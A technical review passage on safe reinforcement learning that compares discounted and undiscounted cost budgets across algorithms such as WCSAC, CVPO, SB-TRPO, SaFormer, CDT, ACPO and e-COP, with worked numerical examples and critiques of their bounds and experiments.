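Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC) is another off-policy method. According to *GIN* (2022), it predicts the mean and variance of discounted cost, combines them into a CVaR estimate, and requires that estimate to be at most d at every time step. The formula does not convert d from episode cost to discounted cost, so the number the user supplies sets its scale. In their comparison, Kim and Oh gave WCSAC the same limit as TRC.

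An error in the converted budget or the critic that predicts discounted cost is harder to correct than an error in PPO-Lagrangian's critic. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that WCSAC updates its multiplier from the critic's risk estimate, so the penalty stays too weak if the critic underestimates the risk. Suppose an algorithm converts an episode budget of 25 to a limit of 2.5 on mean predicted discounted cost, and its critic predicts 20% too little. At a steady rate of violations, the multiplier stops rising when the true episode cost is about 31. A multiplier updated from measured episode costs, as in PPO-Lagrangian, would keep rising until those costs fell to 25.

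Tetteh and Fleming avoided the conversion in their version of WCSAC by fixing the multiplier at 5, so the policy update did not use a budget. They then compared the worst tenth of measured episode costs with a limit of 25. The method met this limit with every random seed in two of the four locomotion tasks.

Some papers use one limit for both episode cost and discounted cost. *CSPO* (2026), for example, defines its limit on discounted cost but plots episode cost against "the cost limit". Sharing a limit causes no error if the algorithm measures the cost of finished episodes, but a code library's settings may not show whether it does. In FSRL, the off-policy SAC-Lagrangian agent stores the user's cost limit unchanged and has a default γ of 0.99. In a 1,000-step task, that limit is correct for measured episode costs but ten times too loose for predicted discounted costs.

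Lim and Yoo's comparison of sampled costs with critic values is the closest experiment to an ablation of this choice. Critic values controlled episode cost less reliably, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the conversion because the two versions also differed in how they estimated cost.

### When the conversion is exact

Liu and colleagues state the assumption behind their formula, which is that a violation is equally likely at every time step. To see what happens without it, let $p_t$ be the expected cost at step t and $\bar p$ its average over the episode. The difference between the true discounted cost and the converted episode cost is

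$$J_C^\gamma - \frac{1-\gamma^T}{(1-\gamma)T}\,J_C^T = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,(p_t-\bar p).$$

If expected cost is the same at every step, each term is zero and the conversion is exact. For other cost patterns, the terms can still cancel at a particular value of γ. But the right-hand side is a polynomial in γ with coefficients $p_t-\bar p$, so it is zero for every γ only if expected cost is constant.

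This condition concerns the average over many episodes, so individual episodes can be uneven. A robot could have all 25 violations in one burst, and the conversion would still be nearly exact if the burst was equally likely to come at any time. The conversion fails when violations tend to come at a particular stage of the episode. The converted budget is too strict if expected cost falls as the episode goes on, and too loose if it rises.

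With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, using the converted budget of about 2.5 is equivalent to keeping the budget at 25 and multiplying every step's discount weight by 10. A violation then counts as 10 violations on the first step, about 1 at step 229, and 0.0004 on the last step. Three violations at the start have a discounted cost of 2.97, which exceeds the converted budget. The robot can spend the last 633 steps in hazards and stay within the budget, because the discounted cost of those steps is just under 2.5.

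The two policies from the worked case show both errors. The converted constraint rejects policy A, whose 20 early violations are within the true budget, and accepts policy B, whose 400 late violations exceed it.

Converting the budget makes it right for policies whose violations are evenly spread, but the converted budget can reject safe policies as well as accept unsafe ones. An unconverted budget of 25 is too loose for most policies, but it never rejects one whose episode cost is within 25.

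### Episodes that end early

The formula also needs a value for T, which varies if episodes can end early, for example when a walking robot falls. Suppose a designer converts a budget of 25 with T = 1,000 and gets 2.5, but the current policy always falls after 100 steps. Those 100 steps have a total weight of 63.4. If violations are evenly spread over them, the discounted constraint allows only 3.9 violations per episode.

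Using the average length does not solve the problem, because the conversion is not linear in T. If half the episodes last 100 steps and half last 1,000, the average is 550 and the formula gives a budget of 4.53. If the expected cost is the same on every step until the episode ends, the correct budget is 3.71, and a budget of 4.53 would allow about 30 violations per episode on average. The correct budget also changes as the robot learns to stay upright for longer, so a value that the designer calculates before training becomes outdated.

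Ending an episode early can also make a dangerous policy look safe, because no more costs follow. Kim and Oh prevented this in a navigation task for a wheeled Jackal robot by ending the episode at a collision and adding a cost equal to the number of steps remaining. In a 1,000-step episode, a collision at step 550 would cost 450, far above a budget of 25. But with γ = 0.99, this single cost adds only 1.8 to the discounted cost, and the policy would still meet a converted budget of 2.5. The rule makes undiscounted totals comparable between short and long episodes, but a policy with late collisions can still meet a discounted limit.

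### Predictions from replayed states

The discounted cost in a CMDP is measured from the first state of an episode. CVPO instead averages the critic's predictions over states from the replay buffer, which come from all stages of an episode. This changes which violations the constraint is likely to miss.

First suppose that the buffer contains only states from the current policy, with every stage equally represented, and that the critic is accurate and counts no cost after the episode ends. By the identity from the previous section, with γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, episode cost is then 10 times the average prediction plus 0.99 times the prediction at the start. The table compares the two ways of applying a converted budget of 2.5:

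| | Prediction at the start | Average over the whole episode |
|---|---:|---:|
| Policy A (episode cost 20) | 18.2, rejected | 0.20, accepted |
| Policy B (episode cost 400) | 0.24, accepted | 40.0, rejected |
| Violations allowed, all at the start | 2 | 79 |
| Violations allowed, evenly spread | 25 | 27.7 |
| Violations allowed, all at the end | 633 | 25 |

Averaging over the episode gives the right answer for both policies. It is too lenient towards early violations, but the largest episode cost it allows is 79 instead of 633. For this budget, predictions from all stages of the episode are a better guide than the prediction at the start, even though they no longer measure the discounted cost in the CMDP.

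A real replay buffer also contains states that earlier policies visited. Suppose half of its states come from an early policy that often got stuck among hazards. The current policy's predicted cost might average 6 from those states and 1 from the states it now visits. The average over the buffer is then 3.5, which exceeds the converted budget even though the current policy's own episodes would cost only about 11. The average can also be too low when the policy starts to visit a dangerous area that is still rare in the buffer. The predicted cost from that area then has little effect on the average, and the critic has had few examples to learn it from.

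A stricter alternative is to apply the converted budget separately in every state. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, describe a general strategy of this kind, in which methods turn a limit on a policy's total cost into limits on its decisions at each step. *GIN* writes WCSAC's constraint for every time step, and Liu and colleagues' appendix writes CVPO's for every state. If the predicted cost really is at most 2.5 in every state the robot visits, the same identity limits episode cost to

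$$2.5\,\bigl(1 + 0.01 \times 999\bigr) \approx 27.5,$$

whatever the timing of the violations. Policy B would fail this test when it reached the hazards, where its predicted cost is about 98. Policy A would also fail, because three violations in quick succession are enough to exceed 2.5.

CVPO's main equations limit only the average over states, so they do not enforce this stronger condition. Liu and colleagues suggest that CVPO still satisfies the constraint state by state, because it calculates the action weights separately for each replayed state. They cite its low third quartile of episode cost as evidence. That result is consistent with their explanation, but a policy can have low episode costs and still exceed 2.5 in some states.

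### A budget of zero

A budget of zero needs no conversion, because zero times any average weight is still zero. If costs are never negative, the timing of violations doesn't matter either, because the discounted and undiscounted constraints are equivalent at a zero budget. Negative costs could cancel positive ones. With γ = 0.99, for example, a cost of 1 on the first step and about −1.01 on the second have a discounted sum of zero, even though the first step was unsafe.

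*SB-TRPO*, which relies on this equivalence, addresses tasks where any violation, such as a robot colliding with a person, is unacceptable. The paper accepts positive budgets for costs like battery use or wear, but argues that for catastrophic failures such budgets set an arbitrary amount of acceptable harm.

A cost budget of zero is difficult for earlier methods. A Lagrange multiplier can only rise, because measured cost is never below the budget. CPO spends much of its time in recovery steps, which ignore reward. *SB-TRPO* gives a small example in which these steps prevent CPO from finding the best policy. The agent can move to a second state, where one action is safe and another incurs a cost. The best policy moves there and takes the safe action. CPO reduces cost partly by making the agent less likely to enter the second state, and its later updates never increase that probability.

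SB-TRPO instead calculates how much an update within the trust region could reduce cost and requires only a fixed fraction of that reduction, 75% in the main experiments. This leaves room in the update to improve reward. With finitely many states and actions, exact updates of this kind converge to the lowest possible cost and to the highest reward among policies with that cost.

With neural networks, SB-TRPO still had costs well above zero on the harder tasks. At the hardest level of the Goal task, the Point robot had no violations in 68% of episodes, and the average cost over all episodes was 18. The remaining episodes therefore averaged about 56 violations. CPO, also with a budget of zero, was safer, with no violations in 86% of episodes and an average cost of 9.3, but its average reward was negative. In the easier Circle task with the Car robot, SB-TRPO had no violations in 99% of episodes.

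*SB-TRPO* also tested four of the comparison methods with a budget of 15. In the Car robot's Circle task, this budget reduced CPO's share of episodes without violations from 99% to 54%, while its reward from those episodes rose from 0.96 to 8.3. In a swimming task with a speed limit, the share fell from 99% to 0.1% and the reward stayed close to zero.

Discounting does not change which policies satisfy a zero budget, but it affects how easily an algorithm can find them. Suppose an update uses 20 episodes of 1,000 steps, and the only violation occurs at step 900 of one episode. With γ = 0.99, the average discounted cost is about 0.000006. The policy still violates the constraint, but the exact gradient of discounted cost is tiny and easily lost in sampling noise. Most code leaves out the outer step weight, which restores the penalty on actions shortly before the violation. However, an action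 500 steps earlier that made the violation unavoidable still receives only 0.7% of the penalty it would receive without discounting.

*SB-TRPO* attributes the remaining violations partly to sparse cost signals and noisy gradient estimates from limited samples. Every method in its comparison used a discount factor of 0.99, so the results do not show how much discounting added to these problems.

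## SaFormer and offline learning: the same algorithms tested under both criteria

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded runs and never runs its own policy during training. This suits tasks such as driving or medical treatment, where trial and error could hurt someone. But it also means the program cannot run the current policy and add up its costs, which is how PPO-Lagrangian stays near its budget. *SaFormer* compares the same offline algorithms under a discounted and an undiscounted budget.

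### Why offline critics discount

An offline Lagrangian method has to adjust its multiplier using a cost critic's predictions. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain why errors in these predictions do more harm than errors in predicted reward. If a critic overestimates the reward of every action by the same amount, the best action stays the same. But the algorithm compares predicted cost with a fixed budget, so even a small underestimate can make an unsafe policy appear to be within budget.

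Such errors are common offline. The critic's training target includes its own prediction for the action that the new policy would take next. If no recorded run contains that action, its prediction is unsupported by data, and the agent cannot try the action to correct it. The Bellman update then passes the error back to earlier states, and with γ = 1 the error does not shrink. Because a running robot repeats nearly the same movements, the error can also return undiminished to the state where it began.

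*On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives another reason to discount. It proves that lowering the discount factor for reward is equivalent to planning for the worst case among a set of possible models of the environment, which makes the agent more cautious where data are scarce. Lowering the discount factor for cost should have the opposite effect, because giving less weight to distant costs makes a policy look safer. A lower γ may therefore make a cost critic's estimates more stable but also more optimistic.

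### A sequence model with a remaining budget

SaFormer builds on Decision Transformer instead of using Bellman updates. Decision Transformer treats a run as a sequence of states, actions and remaining rewards, and learns to predict the next action much as a language model predicts the next word. SaFormer adds two inputs, the budget and the *cost-to-go*, which is the cost the agent may still incur. In training, the cost-to-go is the total cost recorded from the current step to the end of the run. When the trained agent runs, the cost-to-go starts at the budget, and the program subtracts each new cost. With a budget of 4,300 and a cost of 4.5 on the first step, the next cost-to-go is 4,295.5.

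At each step, SaFormer generates 128 targets for the remaining reward and an action for each. A second network predicts the future cost of each action. SaFormer discards actions whose predicted cost exceeds the cost-to-go, then takes the remaining action with the highest reward target. If no action passes, it generates new targets and actions. In a test on three datasets with three budgets each, SaFormer met all nine budgets with this check and only three without it.

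*SaFormer* calls the second network a critic, but this network learns from recorded totals rather than from its own predictions, so $\gamma$ can be 1. For a discounted budget, *SaFormer* multiplies the recorded cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ before training.

### Results under both criteria

The main comparison uses HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with 1,000-step episodes, and three datasets from the public D4RL collection. The "medium" dataset contains runs of a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" contains runs from earlier in its training, and "medium-expert" mixes medium and expert runs. The cost at each step is the total torque on the joints, a measure of motor wear, so an undiscounted budget is the natural choice.

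*SaFormer* compares three other methods. BCQ-Lagrangian adds a Lagrange multiplier to BCQ, an offline method that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. CPQ uses a cost critic to penalise unsafe actions and exclude them from policy updates. Decision Transformer has no cost constraint, so its policy is the same in both tests. Each cell gives the average cost, then the average return:

| Test and dataset | Limit | SaFormer | BCQ-Lagrangian | CPQ | Decision Transformer |
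|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| γ = 0.99, medium | 400 | 398.9 / 4,519 | 421.7 / 4,735 | 400.8 / 4,728 | 441.9 / 4,987 |
| γ = 0.99, medium-replay | 400 | 397.4 / 3,322 | 417.9 / 3,604 | 409.6 / 3,731 | 436.2 / 4,270 |
| γ = 0.99, medium-expert | 400 | 395.2 / 9,125 | 425.1 / 4,642 | 393.9 / 9,870 | 429.8 / 5,054 |
| γ = 1, medium | 4,490 | 4,487 / 4,661 | 4,530 / 4,729 | 4,548 / 5,412 | 4,532 / 4,987 |
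| γ = 1, medium-replay | 4,300 | 4,290 / 3,019 | 4,444 / 3,191 | 4,408 / 4,318 | 4,449 / 4,270 |
| γ = 1, medium-expert | 4,300 | 4,297 / 11,000 | 4,469 / 4,903 | 4,370 / 9,221 | 4,479 / 5,054 |

SaFormer met all six limits, three discounted and three undiscounted. BCQ-Lagrangian met none. CPQ met one discounted limit, missed another by less than 1, and exceeded all three undiscounted limits.

*SaFormer* attributes the instability of BCQ-Lagrangian and CPQ at γ = 1 to an inherent problem of Q-learning, the family of methods that train critics with Bellman updates. The final costs do not clearly show this instability, because they vary about as much in the discounted tests after adjusting for the tenfold difference in scale. The evidence therefore has to come from the training curves.

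Judging by their final costs, the baselines responded less to the constraint at γ = 1. Measured from Decision Transformer's cost, the reduction BCQ-Lagrangian achieved was 16% to 51% of that needed to meet the constraint with discounting, but only 3% to 6% without it. CPQ achieved at least 73% with discounting and at most 61% without it, and on the medium dataset its undiscounted cost was higher than Decision Transformer's.

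This task is especially hard for an undiscounted critic because the robot incurs a cost of about 4.5 on every step. If training treats the 1,000-step limit as an interruption, no finite prediction satisfies the Bellman equation, and each round of updates adds about 4.5 to the prediction. If training treats the limit as the end of the episode, a finite solution exists but is slow to learn. When the critic's input doesn't include the time, each step has, in effect, a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the last, so a round of exact updates removes only about 0.1% of the error. After 500 rounds, 61% of the initial error remains, compared with less than 1% for γ = 0.99.

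### Does the comparison isolate the criterion?

The two tests differ in their limits as well as in γ. Decision Transformer's policies are the same in both, so comparing their costs gives a rough conversion between the limits. Their undiscounted costs are 10.2 to 10.4 times their discounted costs, close to the factor of 10 that constant costs would give. At these rates, a discounted limit of 400 corresponds to an episode cost of about 4,100, so the undiscounted limits of 4,300 and 4,490 look easier to meet. If so, stricter limits don't explain why the baselines did worse at γ = 1.

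However, the conversion assumes that a policy reduces torque evenly throughout the episode, and the medium dataset gives reason to doubt this. Only about 10% of its runs cost less than 4,490, and *SaFormer* raised the undiscounted limit from 4,300 to 4,490 because the lower value was too far outside the data. Yet SaFormer and CPQ reached discounted costs of about 400 on the same dataset, possibly by using less torque early in the episode. If Decision Transformer's policy used 1.1 units less torque on each of the first 50 steps, its discounted cost would fall from 442 to about 399, but its episode cost only from 4,532 to 4,477. The discounted limit may therefore have been easier to meet. Checking this would require the undiscounted costs of the policies trained with γ = 0.99, which the paper does not report.

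The experiment also changes the training and scoring criteria together. It does not train a critic with γ = 0.99 and a converted budget of 430, then score the policy against an episode budget of 4,300. That conversion might work well here because torque is nearly constant over time. The results are evidence that undiscounted critics are hard to train offline, but they do not show that discounted critics fail to meet an undiscounted budget.

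SaFormer was less reliable on other robots. The researchers also tested four undiscounted budgets on each of nine datasets. SaFormer met 11 of 12 budgets for HalfCheetah and 10 of 12 for a hopping robot, but only 5 of 12 for a walking one. In one case, the walker's cost was 3,039 against a budget of 1,877. The hopper and walker can fall, which ends the episode, so some of the lowest-cost recorded runs may be low only because the robot fell early.

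### Cost-conditioned models and the DSRL benchmark

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) also takes an undiscounted cost-to-go as input, but has no second network to check actions. Liu, Guo and colleagues found that adding this input to Decision Transformer was not enough to keep costs within the limit. On five Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks with a cost limit of 10, Decision Transformer with this input had an average episode cost of about 44, compared with 7 for CDT, 27 for BCQ-Lagrangian and 28 for CPQ.

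Part of the problem was that a user can request more reward than any recorded run earned within the budget. CDT's training data therefore include extra copies of the best safe runs, labelled with such targets, so that the model learns to prioritize staying within the budget over reaching the requested reward. Without these copies, its average cost was about 15. CDT also samples its actions from a distribution, and a deterministic version had an average cost of about 46.

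*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced DSRL, a collection of more than 75,000 recorded runs from 38 tasks. Its safety score is the *normalised cost*, the undiscounted episode cost divided by the limit, and a policy counts as safe if its score is at most 1. The published scores are averages over three limits, which are 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 for the other tasks. A method can therefore count as safe even if it breaks the strictest limit. For example, a method with an episode cost of 30 at all three Safety-Gymnasium limits scores 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, an average of 0.875.

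CDT's average normalised cost was 1.06 on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, compared with 3.29 for BCQ-Lagrangian and 2.79 for CPQ. Imitating only the safe runs gave a cost of 0.75 but less reward than CDT.

The benchmark also includes two nearly identical versions of the Circle task, one with longer episodes. With the Car robot, BCQ-Lagrangian's normalised cost was 1.89 in the shorter version and 5.25 in the longer one. Discounting could contribute to this increase, because a fixed γ leaves out more of the cost as episodes get longer. But the normalised cost of CDT, which doesn't discount its cost-to-go, also rose from 0.95 to 1.73, so longer episodes must cause other difficulties too.

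Later work has kept the undiscounted score. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) trains with information about whether each state is safe, but still reports normalised episode cost to allow comparison with earlier results. Its cost limits are stricter, at 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other tasks. *CORMA* (2026), which extends cost-conditioned models to several constraints, describes the same undiscounted cost-to-go as CDT. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe RL* (2025) instead defines the cost of a run as a discounted sum.

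Liu, Li and Zhang (2025) address the mismatch directly in *C2IQL*. They identify inaccurate discounted approximations of the constraint as an obstacle for their critic-based method, and add a model that reconstructs undiscounted costs from discounted values. They report higher rewards than the baselines on DSRL while meeting the constraints. Such a model needs further information, such as when costs usually occur, because a single discounted value cannot determine the episode cost, as policies A and B show.

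### When a discounted limit can replace a cumulative one

In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) keep the discount and ask how high γ must be. They use hospital records to train a policy for treating sepsis. Its predictions are unreliable for combinations of patient state and treatment that the records do not cover, so a step with such a combination has a cost $g_h$ of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0. They aim to keep the probability that any uncovered combination occurs by step H below β.

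Their lemma states that, for any β, there are a minimum discount factor and a maximum horizon H for which the constraint

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^h g_h\right] \le \beta$$

is enough to achieve this goal. The proof starts from the fact that the probability of at least one uncovered step is no greater than the expected number of them. It then compares this undiscounted number with the discounted sum. The discounted sum exceeds it by

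$$\sum_{h=H+1}^{\infty}\gamma^h\,\mathbb{E}[g_h] \;-\; \sum_{h=0}^{H}(1-\gamma^h)\,\mathbb{E}[g_h].$$

The first term is the cost after step H, which only the discounted constraint counts, and the second is the amount discounting removes from the cost up to step H. As γ rises, the first term grows and the second shrinks. Once the first exceeds the second, the discounted constraint is stricter.

The argument requires some cost after step H. Suppose that under some policy, step 10 has an 11% chance of being uncovered and every other step is always covered. With γ = 0.99, the policy's discounted cost is 0.099, so it meets a limit of 0.1 even though the probability of an uncovered step is 0.11. A similar policy exists for any γ below 1. If patients who leave the covered region never return to it, the constraint is very strict, because a 0.11% chance of leaving at step 10 uses up the limit.

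To find one γ that works for every policy, Yan and colleagues also assume that the policy's parameters come from a compact set, which for a neural network means the weights are in a closed and bounded set. This assumption is not enough unless the required γ stays below 1 across the whole set. The lemma cannot make a discounted limit stricter than an undiscounted one over a complete fixed-length episode, because no cost remains after the last step.

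The proof first uses a learned model of how patients respond to treatment. To extend the result to real patients, the paper assumes that the model's errors are small when H is modest and γ is close to 1, and acknowledges that this step is heuristic. Raising γ loosens the paper's separate bound on the error in predicted cost, which has $(1-\gamma)^2$ in its denominator. For H = 18, or 72 hours of treatment in four-hour steps, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the part of the bound due to model error about 11 times larger. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the part for steps after H is about 8,300 at γ = 0.99, although the discounted cost cannot exceed 100.

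## ACPO and e-COP: training on average cost or episode cost

Two algorithms from 2024, both by Akhil Agnihotri, Rahul Jain and co-workers, remove the discount instead of raising γ. ACPO (Average-Constrained Policy Optimization) limits the long-run average cost per step, and e-COP (Episodic Constrained Optimization of Policies) limits the undiscounted sum of costs over an episode.

### ACPO: a limit on cost per step

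Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024) argue in *ACPO* that discounted costs push an algorithm towards policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term. Policy B from the worked case fits this description, with 400 late violations but a discounted cost of only 0.24. If the robot keeps repeating this episode, its average cost is 0.4 per step, 16 times a limit of 0.025. The argument applies to the constraint as papers write it, but code that compares undiscounted episode cost with the budget, as the common versions of PPO-Lagrangian do, already counts all 400 violations.

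A critic without a discount has to deal with infinite sums when a task never ends. ACPO avoids them by subtracting the policy's average cost from the cost of every step:

$$\bar V_C(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\bigl(c_t-\bar J_C(\pi)\bigr)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\right].$$

The sum then contains only the extra cost of starting in state s, and it stays finite if the effect of the starting state dies out. $\bar Q_C(s,a)$ is the same sum with a as the first action, and the average-cost advantage is $\bar A_C = \bar Q_C - \bar V_C$. In the earlier example of a ramp that leads to 30 violations 500 steps later, a critic with γ = 0.99 predicts an extra cost of 0.17. The average-cost advantage of taking the ramp is close to 30 if the policy rarely takes it and behaves the same way afterwards.

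Like CPO, ACPO needs to predict the cost of a new policy from the old policy's data. The exact relation is simpler than the discounted one:

$$\bar J_C(\pi')-\bar J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\left[\bar A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\right],$$

where $d^{\pi'}$ is now the share of time that the new policy spends in each state in the long run. To prove it, write the advantage as the immediate cost, minus the old average, plus $\bar V_C$ of the next state, minus $\bar V_C$ of the present one. In the long run, the next state has the same distribution as the present one, so the two $\bar V_C$ terms cancel and only the difference between the averages remains.

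ACPO then replaces the new policy's states with the old policy's, as CPO does, and looks for the highest reward advantage subject to a trust region and

$$\bar J_C(\pi_k)+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\left[\bar A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right]\le \bar d,$$

where $\bar d$ is the budget per step. Both terms on the left are costs per step, so the formula needs no factor of 1/(1−γ) or episode length of the kind that is missing from some CPO code.

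In practice, ACPO estimates the average cost from each batch and trains a critic on the cost minus that average. It also uses generalised advantage estimation with λ = 0.95, so a prediction error 100 steps after an action has a direct weight of about 0.006 in that action's estimated advantage. Even without γ, λ still reduces the weight of later prediction errors, and ACPO relies on its critic to account for harm that comes much later.

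### Why CPO's bound becomes empty as γ approaches 1

Setting γ very close to 1 in CPO might seem to achieve the same thing. But the worst-case bound that Achiam and colleagues proved does not survive the change. To compare it with an average, multiply it by 1−γ, which turns a discounted total into a cost per step. The amount by which a new policy may exceed the budget is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{1-\gamma}.$$

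With δ = 0.01, this bound is about 14 times $\epsilon_C$ for γ = 0.99, 141 times for γ = 0.999 and 1,414 times for γ = 0.9999. The largest expected advantage, $\epsilon_C$, does not shrink to zero as γ approaches 1, because the discounted advantage approaches the average-cost advantage. The bound therefore goes to infinity, although a robot that incurs a cost of at most 1 per step can never exceed its budget by more than 1 per step. Agnihotri and colleagues prove the matching result for reward, where the guaranteed change goes to minus infinity.

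The cause is a pessimistic step in CPO's proof. It allows for one different action to change which states the robot visits throughout the effective horizon. With γ = 0.999, that horizon is 1,000 steps, even if the robot would return to its usual routine after 50.

ACPO's bound depends instead on how quickly the process *mixes*, that is, forgets where it started. Let ρ be the largest eigenvalue below 1 of the matrix of transition probabilities. The influence of the starting state shrinks by roughly this factor at each step, so with ρ = 0.98 it halves about every 34 steps. The bound is

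$$\bar J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le \bar d+\sqrt{2(\delta+V_{\max})}\;\sigma\,\bar\epsilon_C,\qquad \sigma=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}.$$

$V_{\max}$ is the square of the amount by which the current policy is over budget, or zero if it is within budget. No discount factor appears, so nothing goes to infinity unless the mixing time does.

However, the inequality behind this bound fails in a simple case. Suppose a robot moves between two areas, a hazard that costs 1 per step and a clear area that costs nothing. In either area, the action "stay" takes it to the other area with probability 1%, and "go" does so with probability 99%. The old policy chooses "go" 1% of the time in the hazard and otherwise chooses "stay". The new policy always chooses "stay". The old policy spends 33.6% of its time in the hazard and the new one 50%, so the average cost rises by 0.164. With σ = 7.1, the value for the slowest-mixing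 policy, the paper's inequality allows a rise of at most 0.126.

The square root appears to be the mistake. With 1/(1−ρ), which is 50 here, the upper limit on the rise is 0.221 and the inequality holds. An older bound for average reward used Kemeny's constant, the expected number of steps to reach a state drawn at random from the long-run distribution. That constant is 51 here, which is also large enough. Agnihotri and colleagues present σ as a tighter replacement, but it is too small for slowly mixing processes.

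Even with the larger factor, ACPO's guarantee stays finite where CPO's does not, but it is loose. For δ = 0.0001, the value used in the experiments, and ρ = 0.98, $\bar\epsilon_C$ must be below about 0.0014 to limit the excess to one violation per 1,000 steps.

CPO can still behave well at high γ, even when its bound is vacuous. Multiplying its surrogate constraint by 1−γ gives almost the same constraint as ACPO's. When ρ = 0.98, a difference in starting state that adds 50 violations without discounting adds 47.7 with γ = 0.999 and 33.6 with γ = 0.99. On such a task, CPO with γ = 0.999 and an accurate critic would compute nearly the same updates as ACPO.

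### ACPO's experiments

Agnihotri and colleagues compared ACPO with several methods on the Circle and Gather tasks from the CPO paper and on two traffic simulations, one where the agent controls the lights of a three-by-three road network and one where it controls vehicles at a bottleneck. They trained CPO and PCPO, a close variant, with γ = 0.999. At regular intervals during training, they ran each policy without random exploration for ten trajectories of 1,000 steps and averaged the results. They repeated every training run five times.

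In Point-Gather, ACPO earned 52.5% more reward than CPO and 36.1% more than PCPO, without more violations. In Ant-Gather, the gains were 41.1% and 61.5%. ACPO came close to the cost limit in the simpler tasks but had more violations in the traffic simulations.

Whether these gains come from removing the discount depends on how long the episodes were. The paper's appendix gives no episode lengths and refers to Achiam and colleagues for task details. In their version, Point-Gather lasts 15 steps. With γ = 0.999, the last step keeps 98.6% of its weight. Because no reward in this task is negative, a policy that earns the most discounted reward under a discounted constraint can then fall short of the best undiscounted result by at most 1.4%, so at this length discounting cannot explain a gain of 52.5%.

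The episodes may have been longer, since the evaluation used 1,000 steps. Over 1,000 steps, the last step has a weight of 0.37, so discounting could matter more. The plots do not show whether the episodes were longer. In Ant-Circle, the axis for "average" cost runs to about 21, but the cost of a step is at most 1, so the curves seem to show totals per episode.

Ant-Gather is less clear. With 500 steps, the last step has a weight of 0.61, so discounting could have a large effect. But for discounting alone to produce a gain of 41.1%, CPO would have to earn its reward at the very start of the episode and ACPO at around step 344 or later. That seems unlikely because the ant can collect apples as soon as it finds them.

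ACPO also differs from CPO in its recovery step. CPO's step only reduces cost, while ACPO's combines the direction that reduces cost fastest, with weight t, and the direction that reduces *reward* fastest, with weight 1−t. Agnihotri and colleagues reason that in these tasks less reward also means fewer violations. Setting t to 1 gives CPO's recovery step, and the main experiments use 0.75. When they varied t, 0.75 and 1 performed best across the tasks. This suggests that the new recovery step is not the main source of the gains either, but the test only compares settings of ACPO, not ACPO with CPO.

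Implementation details could matter more. All methods rescaled their cost advantages before each update, as FSRL does by default, and the resulting distortion may differ between CPO and ACPO. CPO also ran with a trust region 100 times smaller than in its original experiments, and with batches of 2,500 steps instead of 50,000 or 100,000. The "Lagrangian" versions of PPO and of ATRPO, an average-reward method, used a fixed penalty weight, chosen for each task between 0.45 and 0.60, instead of the adaptive multiplier that keeps PPO-Lagrangian near its budget. A cleaner test would run the same code twice and change only the criterion.

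### e-COP: values that depend on the time left

In *e-COP*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2024) limit the undiscounted cost over an episode of H steps. They describe e-COP as the first policy-optimisation algorithm for this problem. The CGPO paper, also from 2024, makes a similar claim for its own method.

For a robot that incurs 0.025 per step, the undiscounted future cost is 25 at the start of a 1,000-step episode but only 2.5 with 100 steps left. e-COP's value functions therefore carry a time index:

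$$V_{C,h}(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=h}^{H}c_k\,\Big|\,s_h=s\right].$$

The best action can also depend on time. Suppose a robot can reach the next goal in 50 steps by a safe route, or in 30 steps by a short cut through a hazard, with 10 violations. Early in the episode, the short cut saves 20 steps, which is worth about 0.4 goals. With 40 steps left, only the short cut reaches the goal, so it is worth a whole goal. If the multiplier penalizes each violation by 0.06 goals, the total penalty is 0.6, and the best policy takes the short cut at the end of the episode but not at the beginning. The *e-COP* paper states that the best policy always depends on time in episodic tasks, which is too strong. If one action is best in every state at every time, the best policy need not depend on time.

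The relation between two policies again has no factor of 1/(1−γ):

$$J_C^H(\pi)-J_C^H(\pi')=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{(s_h,a_h)\sim\pi}\left[A_{C,h}^{\pi'}(s_h,a_h)\right].$$

If the new policy's actions bring 0.01 more cost than usual at each of 200 steps, its episode cost is 2 higher.

e-COP turns this into an update in the style of PPO. It works backwards from the last step to the first. As written, the policy has separate parameters for every time step, and each set starts from those of the following step. For a single constraint, let Ψ be the predicted cost minus the budget. The update increases the predicted reward while keeping down the penalty

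$$\frac{\beta}{2}\left(\max\left\{0,\;\Psi+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right\}^2-\frac{\lambda^2}{\beta^2}\right),$$

where λ is a Lagrange multiplier and β controls how sharply the penalty grows. The penalty begins to act before the policy exceeds its budget. With λ = 10, β = 5 and a budget of 25, it starts at a predicted cost of 23 and grows from there. This is meant to prevent the abrupt changes in behaviour that occur when a penalty switches on only at the limit. The final loss adds another penalty above the budget and, like PPO, clips large changes in action probabilities. It is printed with a minus sign in front of the clipped cost term, which would reward the agent for raising cost. The paper's earlier equations have the correct sign, so this is presumably a misprint.

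e-COP updates the multiplier by adding β times Ψ, evaluated for the old policy against itself. A policy's average advantage over itself is zero, so Ψ here equals the measured episode cost minus the budget. This is the same rule that PPO-Lagrangian uses, with β as the learning rate. e-COP also raises β during training when costs are too high, up to a set maximum.

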